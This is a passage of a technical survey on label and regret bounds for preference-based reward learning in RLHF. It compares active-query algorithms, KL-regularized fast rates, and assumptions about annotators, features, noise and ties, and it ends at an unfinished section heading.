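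For a million rounds, ln T is 13.8. Suppose the learner compares a suboptimal response only with the best one. Under the BTL model, it needs about 125 comparisons if the gap is 1 and about 11,000 if the gap is 0.1. Each comparison adds the gap to the regret, so the total regret is about 125 and 1,100, respectively. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore requires almost 90 times as many labels but increases regret only about ninefold. This is why label bounds tend to contain 1/Δ² and regret bounds 1/Δ.

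*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard regret rates for A responses. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible regret is of order A/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap, and √(AT) in the worst case. The two rates are equal when Δ = √(A/T).

### Asking only when the best response is in doubt

The classical learner gets a label in every round, even after it has found the best response. Sekhari and colleagues count labels separately from rounds. Their algorithm, AURORA, also handles prompts that change from round to round in any order.

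AURORA starts with a class of candidate preference functions and assumes that the true one is among them. It keeps only the candidates that stay close to its own past predictions on the labelled pairs. When a prompt arrives, AURORA finds the best response under each remaining candidate. If these responses are all the same, it shows that response and doesn't request a label. Otherwise it draws two of them and requests a label for which is better.

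At first, AURORA draws the nominees uniformly and keeps a running total of the regret that these draws could have caused. Once the total reaches the order of √(AT), AURORA switches to a rule that makes a response less likely to be drawn as its estimated gap grows. This switch keeps the regret near √(AT) even if the gap is tiny.

The gap Δ affects how many labels AURORA requests, because it requests one only when the remaining candidate functions differ by at least Δ on some pair of responses. Suppose the true function gives response X an advantage of at least Δ over Y, while another remaining candidate ranks Y best. That candidate gives X an advantage of zero or less, so the two functions differ by at least Δ on this pair.

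The eluder dimension limits how often such disagreements can occur. Each input is a prompt with two responses. An input is ε-independent of earlier inputs if two functions in the class can differ by more than ε on it even though their squared differences on the earlier inputs sum to at most ε². The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of those before it. It measures how many times a learner that has fitted all the earlier data can still be wrong on a new input. For linear functions of d features, it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor.

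Write E for the eluder dimension at scale Δ and τ for the tolerance with which AURORA keeps candidates. Up to logarithms, the guarantees are

labels ≤ min(T, A³τ³E²/Δ²) and regret ≤ min(√(ATτ), A²τ²E/Δ).

AURORA doesn't need to know Δ to achieve either of them. But for linear rewards τ also grows like d, so the label bound becomes A³d⁵/Δ², which is much larger than the d²/Δ² in the paper's abstract. With 10 features, 4 responses per prompt and a gap of 0.1, that is 640 million labels before constants. The powers of A arise partly because AURORA draws its pairs at random and often misses the most informative one. For an ordinary dueling bandit, AURORA's gap-dependent regret bound is A² times larger than the best known rate.

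Sekhari and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For every method with the best worst-case regret, there is an instance with gap Δ = √(A/T) on which it needs on the order of A/Δ² labels. At that gap A/Δ² equals T, so the method has to ask for labels in a constant share of rounds. No such method can therefore have a better general dependence on Δ. Unlike the bound of Komiyama and colleagues, this one covers only one gap for each T.

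Real prompts include near-ties, so a second theorem drops the assumption of a minimum gap. Let T_ε be the number of rounds in which the prompt's smallest gap is at most ε. The label bound then becomes the smallest value, over all ε, of

T_ε² · τ/A + A³τ³E²/ε²,

or T if that is smaller. The square in the first term makes the bound very sensitive to near-ties. With a million rounds and τ equal to A, 1,000 close prompts are enough to make it useless.

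Under the margin condition from the analysis of fixed datasets, where the share of prompts with gaps below ε is ε^q, the best choice of ε gives a label bound of order T^(2/(q+1)). If gaps are evenly spread (q = 1), the bound is no better than asking for a label every time. At q = 3 it falls to order √T, but then only one prompt in a thousand may have a gap below 0.1.

### Asking until every pair is precise enough

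*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) removes the dependence on the number of responses by assuming that rewards are linear in d features. Its algorithm, Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), first draws one response at random. For every other response, it estimates the reward advantage over the random one and adds a bonus for uncertainty, then selects the response with the highest total.

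If the uncertainty of this pair is below a fixed threshold, APPO shows the pair without asking for a label. Otherwise it redraws the first response from a separate randomised policy, asks for a label and refits the weights. It also updates the policy by multiplying each response's probability by an exponential of its estimated advantage.

Each label that APPO requests adds a minimum amount of information about some direction, so a threshold of Γ limits it to about d/Γ² labels, up to a logarithm. To guarantee that the selected response is the best one, Γ must be about Δ/√d divided by the curvature constant. This gives a label bound of order d²/Δ² and a regret bound of order d²/Δ, neither of which grows with T. Both bounds omit a factor equal to the square of the curvature constant. This factor is about 26 when rewards differ by at most 1 and more than 22,000 when they can differ by 5.

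This label bound has the same form as the worst-case bound for a well-chosen query design with the required accuracy set to Δ, because the threshold does not depend on how clear each pair is. APPO keeps requesting labels for pairs with an obvious winner until it has estimated their reward differences precisely enough to settle the closest pair. AURORA stops requesting labels as soon as all its candidates give the same winner. APPO has the advantage of attaining the rate without choosing which prompts arrive.

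Ji and colleagues report improving on AURORA's label bound by a factor of A³, treating τ as a constant. For linear rewards the factor is A³d³, which still leaves out the curvature constants.

APPO has a smaller bound, but it requires the value of Δ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values. If the chosen value is above the true gap, however, APPO stops requesting labels too early and can lose up to that value in every later round.

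The regret bound also counts only the first response, on the grounds that users pick the better of the responses they see. The second response is always random. A system could avoid most of the loss from this randomness by showing the random response only when it asks for a label. The extra regret would then be at most proportional to the number of labels, which is of order d²/Δ² instead of d²/Δ.

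### Finding a policy without a reward model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) skip the reward model. They study tasks with H steps, where the learner observes one of S states at each step and chooses one of A actions. The goal is to identify the optimal policy exactly with probability at least 1 − δ.

The Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD) algorithm starts with the last step. In each state, it compares actions until one beats every other with enough confidence. It then moves back one step and tries each action there, then follows the policy it has already found for the remaining steps. To reach all the states it needs, it explores the earlier steps with a bonus for rarely visited states. This exploration requires no labels.

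A person compares two batches of M sequences each and picks the batch with the higher average reward. Comparing single sequences can favour the wrong action. In an example adapted from the paper, the first action gives a reward of 10 with probability 10% and 0.9 otherwise, while the second always gives 1. The first action has the higher average, 1.81, but it wins only 10% of single comparisons. In batches of ten, it wins whenever at least one of its sequences earns the large reward, which happens 65% of the time.

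The number of sequences that BSAD needs is of order

H³ · M · S · A³ · ln(1/δ) / (g·p)².

Here g is the smallest amount by which an optimal action's chance of winning a batch comparison exceeds one half, and p is the highest achievable probability of visiting the hardest state to reach. BSAD requests at most one label per 2M sequences, so the label count has no separate factor M. But each label takes more work when the batch is larger, because someone has to judge 2M sequences to give it.

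Two assumptions make this result hard to apply to language models. First, the annotator always picks the batch with the higher average, so the randomness comes only from the sequences, not from human error. Zhang and colleagues explain that other choice models would change the definition of g. Second, BSAD learns about each state separately. If a language model's state is the text written so far, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the response. Leaving out the reward model avoids its errors but loses the shared features that let a label on one pair provide information about other pairs.

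### Which result came first

Zhang and colleagues describe BSAD as the first RLHF algorithm with an instance-dependent sample complexity. Two other groups claim to be first on different problems. Chen and Tan claim the first instance-dependent lower bound for fixed preference datasets, and Zhao and Jun claim priority for choosing pairs to train a reward model.

| Method | Source of labels | Goal | What the bound limits |
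|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA (2023) | Prompts arrive; learner decides when to ask | Low regret | Regret and labels |
| APPO (2024) | Prompts arrive; learner decides when to ask | Low regret for the first response | Regret and labels |
| BSAD (2024) | Learner generates and compares batches | Exactly optimal policy | Sequences generated |
| RL-LOW (2024) | Fixed dataset | Best response to each prompt | Expected shortfall |
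| Zhao and Jun (2026) | Learner picks pairs from a pool | Correct order within every pair | Labels |

Chen and Tan's claim is compatible with all the others, since only RL-LOW has to work with whatever pairs the dataset contains. The claim for BSAD is too broad as worded, because AURORA already had a gap-dependent label bound, and Sekhari and colleagues extended it to multi-step tasks by running one copy of AURORA per step. In that extension, the expert judges each action by what would happen if the expert took over afterwards. The learner can outperform the expert but need not find the optimal policy. BSAD may therefore still be the first for exact identification of the optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues leave AURORA out of their comparison of algorithms.

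AURORA's bound also applies to Zhao and Jun's goal, although its paper doesn't discuss that goal. Each pair in the pool can be treated as a prompt with two possible responses, so finding the best response to each prompt is the same as ordering each pair. If AURORA cycles through the pool, it eventually completes a pass without asking for any labels, because the total number it asks for is limited. At that point all the remaining candidates order every pair the same way, and with high probability the true function is one of them. For linear rewards this takes on the order of d⁵/Δ² labels, where Δ is the smallest margin in the pool.

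A 2023 theorem therefore already implied a gap-dependent bound on the labels needed to order every pair. Zhao and Jun add a finer measure of difficulty, ρ*, and a lower bound for each instance. Their upper bound is also smaller. In their example with 100 pairs, AURORA's formula gives 8 trillion labels even with its constants left out, while their elimination algorithm needs about 3 billion.

### How a penalty makes small errors cheap

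All these methods need a gap because an unpenalised policy has to commit to one response. If X is better than Y by 0.1 and an estimation error of 0.2 reverses their order, the policy picks Y and loses 0.1. The loss can be about as large as the error. With the usual RLHF penalty for leaving the starting model (the reference policy, π_ref), the objective becomes:

J(π) = expected reward − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

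KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. Penalty strengths of 0.01 to 0.02 are common in practice and correspond to η between 50 and 100.

The policy π* that maximises J gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · e^(ηr). These probabilities change smoothly with the rewards, so a small error in the rewards shifts them slightly instead of reversing a choice. For any policy π, the loss in J compared with π* is exactly KL(π ‖ π*)/η.

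Suppose two responses have equal rewards and the reference policy picks each half the time. If the learner overestimates the first one's reward by e, the loss is about ηe²/8, so halving the error divides the loss by four. With η = 1 and an error of 0.2, the learner picks the first response 55% of the time and the loss is 0.005.

Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t labels, so the loss in round t is of order 1/t. Over a million rounds, the sum of 1/t is about 14, while the sum of 1/√t is about 2,000. Regret therefore grows logarithmically instead of like √T, even without a gap between the responses.

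In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) were the first to prove this for online learning with changing prompts and no special assumption about coverage. Their proof keeps penalty terms that earlier analyses discarded at one step, which gives a sum of squared errors instead of a sum of errors. Their learner observes noisy numerical rewards, but they expect the result to extend to preference labels.

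*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a logarithmic bound for preference labels with a simple algorithm. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, gets a label, refits its model by maximum likelihood and adopts the best policy under that model. It needs no exploration bonus. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal policy gives every response a probability within a factor of e^η of the reference policy's, so responses from the reference policy eventually cover everything the ideal policy might do.

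But that factor also appears in the regret bound. It is 2.7 at η = 1, about 22,000 at η = 10 and 5 × 10²¹ at η = 50. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with six responses, the greedy algorithm did almost as well as algorithms with exploration bonuses. The simulations used η = 1, where the factor is small, so they don't show how well the greedy algorithm does at the weak penalties used in practice.

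### Removing the exponential factor

*Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) removes the exponential factor under an extra assumption. It allows cyclic preferences, where people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which no reward function can describe. The target is then a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat once the objective includes the penalties.

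Their proof uses strong convexity instead of the special properties of the Kullback-Leibler penalty. Strong convexity means that the objective worsens at least quadratically as a policy moves away from the best one. The loss of the learned policy against its strongest opponent is at most of the order of the estimation error times the distance between the two policies, plus the squared error. Strong convexity limits that distance to about the square root of the product of η and the loss. Combining the two bounds gives a loss of order (η + 1) times the squared error.

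With d features, the regret is at most of order ηd⁴(ln T)² or d²√T · ln T, whichever is smaller. This bound also assumes that the learner knows an exploration policy whose responses cover every direction in the feature space. Without this assumption, the exponential factor e^η returns for the Kullback-Leibler penalty, but a chi-squared penalty adds only a factor of η. Like Wu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues count the regret of only one of the two responses, so the bound leaves out the regret from showing the exploratory response.

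Even without the exponential factor, with 10 features and η = 50, the logarithmic bound drops below the √T bound only after about 14 billion rounds, if we ignore constants.

### How the rate depends on the penalty

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows when the fast rate applies with one prompt and K responses whose numerical rewards lie between 0 and 1. If η is below √(T/K), the penalised regret is at most of order ηK(ln T)², and no method can do better than order ηK ln T in the worst case. If η is above √(T/K), the penalty is too weak to help, and the regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

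The fast rate therefore requires more than about η²K rounds. With 100 responses, that is 250,000 rounds at η = 50 and a million at η = 100. A language model has far more possible responses, so most of the reduction in K has to come from features. Larger rewards also delay the fast rate, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying η by ten.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) finds the same transition for fixed datasets with numerical rewards. For S prompts, A responses and a coverage coefficient C, the loss is of order ηSAC/n once n exceeds about η²SAC. For smaller n, it is of order √(SAC/n), the same as without a penalty.

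A separate mechanism can speed up learning without a gap. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses a learner that draws each new batch of pairs from its latest policy. Once the batches are large enough, each update improves the coverage of the next batch, and the error falls exponentially with the number of batches. The paper puts the total number of labels at the order of C · ln(1/ε), compared with C/ε² for a learner restricted to the starting model's responses. The logarithmic count can't hold for arbitrarily small errors with a fixed C, because n noisy labels determine a reward difference only to within about 1/√n, even when the pairs are ideal.

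### A worst-case bound for an easier objective

The fast rates from the penalty hold with the same constants for every reward function in the class, including those with exact ties, so they are not instance-dependent. The quantity that controls them, η, is a setting the developer chooses, not a property of people's preferences. Wu and colleagues therefore call the earlier fast rates "instance-agnostic". The penalty changes the objective, so a policy that divides its choices between two near-tied responses no longer counts as failing to find the better one.

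Low regret on this objective doesn't imply low ordinary regret, as Ji, Zhao and colleagues point out. Suppose two responses differ by 1 in reward and the reference policy picks each half the time. At η = 1, the ideal penalised policy still picks the worse response 27% of the time. A learner that finds this policy incurs no further penalised regret, but its ordinary regret grows by 0.27 for every response it draws.

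Weakening the penalty reduces this loss but also removes the fast rate. If the reference picks the best response with probability p, the ideal penalised policy has an ordinary shortfall of at most ln(1/p)/η. Guaranteeing a shortfall of ε from this bound requires η to be about ln(1/p)/ε. The fast-rate label count, which is proportional to η/ε, then becomes proportional to ln(1/p)/ε², so it again grows with the inverse square of the accuracy. For p = 1% and ε = 0.1, the required η is about 46, close to the values used in practice.

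## What the bounds assume about annotators, features and repeated labels

All the label counts so far depend on assumptions about how people answer and how the features describe responses. The table compares three reward-model results with Heckel and colleagues' ranking method, which assumes the least.

| Assumption | Zhu and colleagues (worst-case) | Chen and Tan | Zhao and Jun (elimination) | Heckel and colleagues |
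|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTL choices with one true reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rewards linear in fixed features | Yes | Yes | Yes | No features |
| Repeated labels on the same pair | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No ties where the order matters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A known limit on the rewards or the slope | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The worst-case and instance-dependent bounds for reward models share the first two assumptions and the last, so both kinds of guarantee fail if people don't share one reward or if the features leave out something that affects it. Only the assumptions about ties and repeated labels are specific to the instance-dependent results.

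### When annotators disagree for good reasons

Under the BTL model, all annotators share the same reward function and disagree only by chance. Liu and colleagues note that real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by lapses or unclear guidelines, which better instructions can reduce, from disagreement caused by tasks that draw on people's own beliefs.

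The second kind is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several labels per pair. In 11% of MultiPref examples and 15% of HelpSteer2 examples, some annotators clearly preferred one response while others clearly preferred the other. Even when trained on every individual label, reward models scored the two responses in these pairs about as far apart as in pairs on which annotators agreed. A learner that uses fitted score differences to decide which pairs are settled could therefore stop requesting labels for these pairs.

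Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices identify only the overall balance of opinion, not the cause of a split. An even split has at least three possible explanations, and two further questions can distinguish them.

| Reason for the even split | How often an annotator asked twice gives two different answers | Share who choose "no preference" if allowed |
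|---|---|---|
| Every annotator answers at random | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 0% | 0% |
| Every annotator sees a tie and has to guess | 50% | 100% |

The BTL margin is zero in all three cases, so the label bounds are the same. If everyone sees a tie, either response will do, but if opinion is firmly divided, whichever response the policy picks will disappoint half the users, however many labels are collected.

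Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by τ, the variance across annotators of their average answers, with answers coded as +1 and −1. They show that two different annotators disagree more often than one annotator asked twice, and that the two rates differ by exactly τ/2. Estimating this difference for a single pair takes many labels. For the gaps in their simulations, their theorem requires about 36,000 ordinary labels, 9,000 repeated pairs of answers and 570 labels with a "no preference" option. The simulations needed only 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each other type.

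Estimating the average τ over many pairs takes far fewer labels per pair. Suppose a developer collects two answers from one annotator and one from another on each of 1,000 pairs. The rate at which the two annotators disagree, minus the rate at which the same annotator gives two different answers, estimates half the average τ with a standard error of about 0.02. The repeated answers have to be far enough apart in time that the annotator doesn't remember the first one.

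A richer model gives each annotator a reliability β and replaces the reward difference Δ with βΔ. For near-ties, an annotator with β = 0.5 provides a quarter as much information as one with β = 1. This model still assumes that everyone shares the same ranking. Personalised reward models drop that assumption by letting the weights depend on information about the annotator, but this leaves more to estimate. As Liu and colleagues point out, someone must first decide whether the target is an average reward, a reward for each group, a reward for each person or some robust compromise. Until someone chooses a target, "the correct order" has no definite meaning, and a label bound can't determine which target to choose.

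### Cycles in the majority's preferences

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B by a reward difference of 5, and the other 40% prefer B by the same amount. A then wins about 60% of the votes, and the fitted reward difference is 0.4. If each label comes from a newly drawn annotator, this disagreement doesn't change the calculation for a single pair, and about 155 labels are enough to find the majority's choice, as for any pair with that margin.

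Disagreement among annotators can cause errors when a reward model combines several pairs. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and every annotator always follows their group's ranking. Two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but no reward function can reproduce the majority's preferences. With equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, a BTL fit gives all the responses the same reward and wrongly predicts an even split on every pair. More labels make the fit more precise but don't correct this error.

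Individuals can have cyclic preferences too. Lee and colleagues cite psychological studies by May (1954) and Tversky (1969) that found such cycles, but these studies don't measure how often cycles occur when people compare answers from language models.

The model of Lee and colleagues allows cyclic preferences by making the probability that A beats B depend on φ(A)ᵀΘφ(B), where Θ is a matrix that changes sign when transposed. With 768 features, Θ has 294,528 free entries, while a linear reward has 768 weights. If Θ has low rank, one of their algorithms has a regret bound with no explicit factor of d, the number of features, but the bound still contains the inverse of a constant that measures how well an exploration policy covers the features. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, this constant can't exceed 1/d, so its inverse contributes a factor of at least d.

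Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, show how to test whether data fit the BTL model, given n items and k comparisons of each pair. When every pair is compared, the smallest departure from BTL that a test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(nk), measured as a root-mean-square difference in win probabilities. A departure of order 1/√n can make the BTL ranking differ from a ranking by average win rate. With 100 items and 10 comparisons per pair, these values are about 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants. The test can therefore detect departures large enough to make the two rankings differ, but it takes 49,500 comparisons of the same 100 items.

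Reward-model datasets compare each item far less often than a public chatbot arena does, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*. In the arena, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses have about N/2 labels. Without features, the BTL model fits any win probabilities on such separate pairs perfectly. A developer can therefore test BTL only in combination with a particular set of features, and a poor fit doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

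### Margins that come from the sampling procedure

A margin may also reflect how developers constructed the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues show that when each pair contains the best of N sampled responses and an independently drawn one, the BTL model holds, but with a different reward from the original. If no single response is very likely, the learned reward is close to (N − 1)·ln F plus a constant, where F is the share of samples that the response beats.

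The learned margin between a response that beats 90% of samples and one that beats half is 0.59 when N = 2 and 8.8 when N = 16, although the responses and the annotators' opinions are the same. The model ranks the two correctly, but the margin in a label bound then depends partly on the dataset designer's choice of N.

In the more common procedure, both responses come from the same N samples, so the chosen one is always better. The BTL model then fails even though the annotators make no mistakes, because no finite reward difference gives a win probability of 1. For reward classes with a fixed limit, the learned margins approach those of the independent case as N grows.

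### Label noise and closeness

Under the BTL model, the frequency of labelling errors indicates the size of the margin, but random mistakes unrelated to the responses give no information about it.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse a dataset in which each label is flipped with probability ε. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, but their correction also applies to reward models. The corrected loss for a label is

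((1 − ε) · loss for the recorded label − ε · loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε).

If labels are flipped at rate ε, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on the unflipped label. The error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so the number of labels needed grows by the square of that factor. Compared with no flips, that is 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10%, 6.3 times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%. The number needed for a majority vote on a single pair scales the same way, because flips multiply the winner's lead over one half by 1 − 2ε.

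Without a correction, flips distort large differences more than small ones. At a flip rate of 10%, a true difference of 1 looks like 0.78 and a difference of 5 looks like 2.1. The order within each pair is still right, but the differences no longer add up across pairs as BTL requires. The correction requires the flip rate ε and uses the same value for every pair. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation.

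Experiments also show that label noise affects the ranking of responses less than the size of the reward differences between them. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flips labels at random in several preference datasets and finds that reward-model accuracy is fairly robust, while the predicted probabilities move towards one half. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average mismatch between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086, apparently because the model trained on the unflipped labels was overconfident.

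The instance-dependent bounds depend on how annotators' error rates change with the closeness of the true scores, which such experiments don't measure. Sun and colleagues assume that errors become more likely as the scores get closer, citing psychological research. The longer version of their paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), simulates annotators who are correct with probability σ(βΔ), where β is 1 by default. This is the BTL model, so the simulations can't test whether people's error rates follow it.

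The curve is hard to measure directly because nobody observes the true margin. If a researcher estimates the margin from the same votes used to measure disagreement, the two are related by definition. A proper test would need a separate measure of the margin, such as quality ratings from other people.

Sun and colleagues assume less about the curve. They require only that annotators become more accurate as the reward difference grows, and that the reward model gets the order right. But their guarantee holds only if the model agrees with almost every label. When both of the guarantee's error parameters are 0.05, the model has to match 99.75% of labels, and the guaranteed rate of correct ordering is still at most 75%. At a margin of 1, even the true reward matches only 73% of BTL labels. So although the weaker assumption is more plausible, the guarantee is of little use for ordinary human labels.

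### Features that stay fixed

Assuming linear rewards is a strong assumption because the features must account for every true reward difference exactly. If the best linear approximation is wrong by up to 0.2, it may give the wrong sign for a pair with a margin of 0.1, however many labels the learner collects. Confidence intervals that ignore this error shrink around the wrong value, and the learner eventually certifies that value as correct.

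Choosing which pairs to label carefully can hide this failure. In the earlier example of two pairs whose feature differences point the same way, the optimal query design used labels only from the pair with the larger difference and inferred the near-tie's sign from them. If something missing from the features reverses the near-tie, that design never collects the label that would reveal the mistake. Labeling a small random sample of pairs as a check would at least give a chance of detecting it.

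Annotators may also ignore some features even when the feature set is complete. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies people who teach a robot how to carry objects. A person may pay attention to the stove but neglect the distance to a bystander. BTL models usually treat answers as if they reflected the whole reward. A model fit to such answers recovers only what people attended to, and more labels of the same kind don't fill in what they ignored.

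In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot identifies neglected features, asks the person about pairs that differ in them, and tells the person what to look at. In simulation, targeting questions at neglected features beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each improved the recovered reward. The method needs a list of meaningful features, which is more often available for robot tasks than for a language model's internal representation.

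Training the whole network changes the features, and with them the coverage and ρ*, so a label count calculated from the old features no longer applies. Zhao and Jun defend freezing the language model because fine-tuning can distort features unpredictably, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of label selection. That is a good reason to freeze features when comparing selection rules, but it doesn't show that full training would need the same number of labels, or even that the same rule would do best.

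Bounds that allow a non-linear reward still need fixed features. Sun and colleagues prove an error bound for neural networks that take a known, fixed embedding as input. With 768 dimensions, and smoothness and regularity parameters both equal to 1, the bound falls like n^(−1/385) in the number of labels n, ignoring logarithms, so halving it would take 2³⁸⁵ times as many labels. If such networks learn from realistic datasets, they must rely on structure that this theory leaves out.

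A developer could bring practice closer to the linear theory by splitting the labels, using one part to train the whole network and the other to fit only a final linear layer on the resulting features. With those features fixed, the second step is an ordinary logistic regression on fresh labels. However, this leaves fewer labels to train the features, and the true reward still has to be linear in the learned features.

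### One recorded answer per pair

Many of the bounds assume that the learner can ask about the same pair repeatedly and get an independent answer each time. Public datasets usually contain only one answer per pair, so the learner can't use repeated labels to resolve a near-tie.

Chen and Tan's method needs repeated labels more than its formulas suggest, because it first converts the vote share on each pair into a reward difference. With one label, the share is 0 or 1. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, clipping turns every label into an estimated difference of +10 or −10. These estimates average 4.6 when the true difference is 1 and 7.6 when it is 2. Two steps of 1 therefore add up to 9.2 on average, while comparing the endpoints directly gives 7.6. Adding more pairs with one label each doesn't remove this bias. Their theorem avoids it because the number of labels on every compared pair grows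 with n.

Maximum likelihood doesn't need repeated labels, because it works directly with individual choices and combines pairs through their shared features. For estimating the weights, a new pair with the same feature difference and margin is as useful as a repeated label, and a pair in a different direction may be more useful because it improves coverage. Collecting one label on each of many pairs therefore doesn't waste labels, provided that the features are right. But developers who do this can't identify the preferred response in a pair without relying on the features, or estimate the noise directly.

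Collecting only one label per pair also makes a reward model's success harder to measure. If annotators follow the BTL model and the margins in a test set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even the true reward matches only 62% of the recorded choices. If the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 3, it matches 79%. A reward model's accuracy has to be judged against this ceiling, which is unknown when each test pair has one label.

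Repeated labels help only to the extent that they are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that annotation conditions change a rater's state and shift many labels together. If any two labels on the same pair of responses have a correlation of 0.1, then 100 labels are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and no number of labels is equivalent to more than 10. Spreading the questions over different people and sessions, rather than asking the same tired annotator again, lowers the correlation.

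### Ties and the smallest margin

Zhao and Jun assume that every pair in the pool has a margin above zero. Chen and Tan assume only that each prompt has a unique best response, but the same difficulty arises when there are many prompts, because the smallest gap is likely to shrink as a guarantee covers more comparisons.

If 10,000 pairs have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest margin is around 0.0001. The table shows how the label requirement changes if the learner may leave the closest pairs undecided. The last column uses the earlier single-pair lower bound at 95% confidence, without any reduction for shared features.

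| Share of pairs left undecided | Smallest margin to settle | Labels needed on a pair with that margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 1.7 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 17 million |
| 1% | 0.01 | 170,000 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 6,800 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1,700 |

Leaving 1% of pairs undecided reduces the number of labels needed for the hardest remaining pair by a factor of 10,000. Guessing on the undecided pairs would get about half of them right. Requiring every pair to be correct is a poor target for a large pool, although it gives a clean definition.

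Ailon (2010), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, adopts the less demanding goal of ordering n items while disagreeing with as few pairwise labels as possible. Each pair has one label, as in most public datasets, and the labels may contain cycles. The adaptive method uses an almost optimal number of queries and doesn't assume a minimum margin. However, it doesn't use shared features, so it can't rank a new response without querying labels for it.

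A small share of errors is harmless only if a small margin means that people are nearly indifferent. If the margin is small because two groups strongly disagree, an error of 0.01 in the average reward can hide a large loss for one group. Offering annotators a "no preference" option helps to distinguish these cases. With that option, 185 labels are enough to estimate the share of annotators who see a tie to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, while forced choices at a margin of 0.1 need at least 1,700 labels to find which response the majority prefers.

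### A budget that depends on the answer

Some unknown quantities appear only in the analysis, while others are inputs to the algorithm. Chen and Tan's method takes the bound on rewards as an input, but not its hardness measure H. They did not adapt Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method partly because it takes an allowed failure probability as an input. To get the exponential rate, that probability would have to be about e^(−n/H), and H depends on the unknown reward. Zhao and Jun's elimination algorithm and greedy rule don't use the smallest margin. The elimination algorithm needs a lower bound on the slope of the logistic curve for its warm-up, but the greedy rule doesn't.

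Even with an algorithm that runs without knowing the hardness, a team can't work out in advance how many labels to buy. A pilot study doesn't solve this. If 55 of 100 annotators choose A, the confidence interval calculated earlier allows a margin of up to about 0.8 in A's favour, but it also allows a tie. A margin of 0.8 would require about 45 labels, while no finite number would be enough for a tie. A pilot gives a finite upper limit only when its interval excludes a tie, and by then it has already settled which option annotators prefer.

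Adaptive stopping rules let the team decide when to stop as labels arrive. Zhao and Jun's elimination algorithm stops when no undecided pairs remain, so easy pools finish early without anyone estimating their difficulty first. Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, the final order is correct and the number of labels stays within a bound. The team can't calculate this bound beforehand because it depends on ρ* and the smallest margin. If the pool contains an exact tie, the bound is infinite and the algorithm may never stop.

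Checking often also requires more labels, though planning the checks in advance reduces the number. Suppose a team checks a pair after 100, 200, 400 labels and so on, up to ten times. Dividing the 5% failure probability equally among the checks gives a half-width of 0.173 at 100 labels, compared with 0.136 for a single planned check and 0.26 for the rule that allows a check after every label. If 70 of the 100 votes favor one response, the interval excludes an even split under the planned schedule but not under the continuous rule. For the same precision, the schedule takes about 1.6 times as many labels as a single check, and waiting for the next check can add more.

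A team that needs a fixed budget can combine a stopping rule with the cap described earlier, set at the worst-case label count for the smallest margin worth settling. At a margin of 0.1, the cap is a few thousand labels per pair. The stopping rule saves labels on every pair with a larger margin. For a whole pool, the team can run a pilot to estimate what share of pairs will reach the cap, which is much easier than estimating the pool's smallest margin.

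The stopping rule relies on confidence intervals that assume the labels are independent draws from the population, which repeated answers from one annotator are not. In the example with a 60–40 split between two groups, eight identical answers from one annotator would exclude an even split at 95% confidence if counted as independent, even though there is a 40% chance that the annotator belongs to the minority. Eight different people would probably give divided answers, and labeling would correctly continue.

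## Whether choosing labels carefully has saved labels in practice

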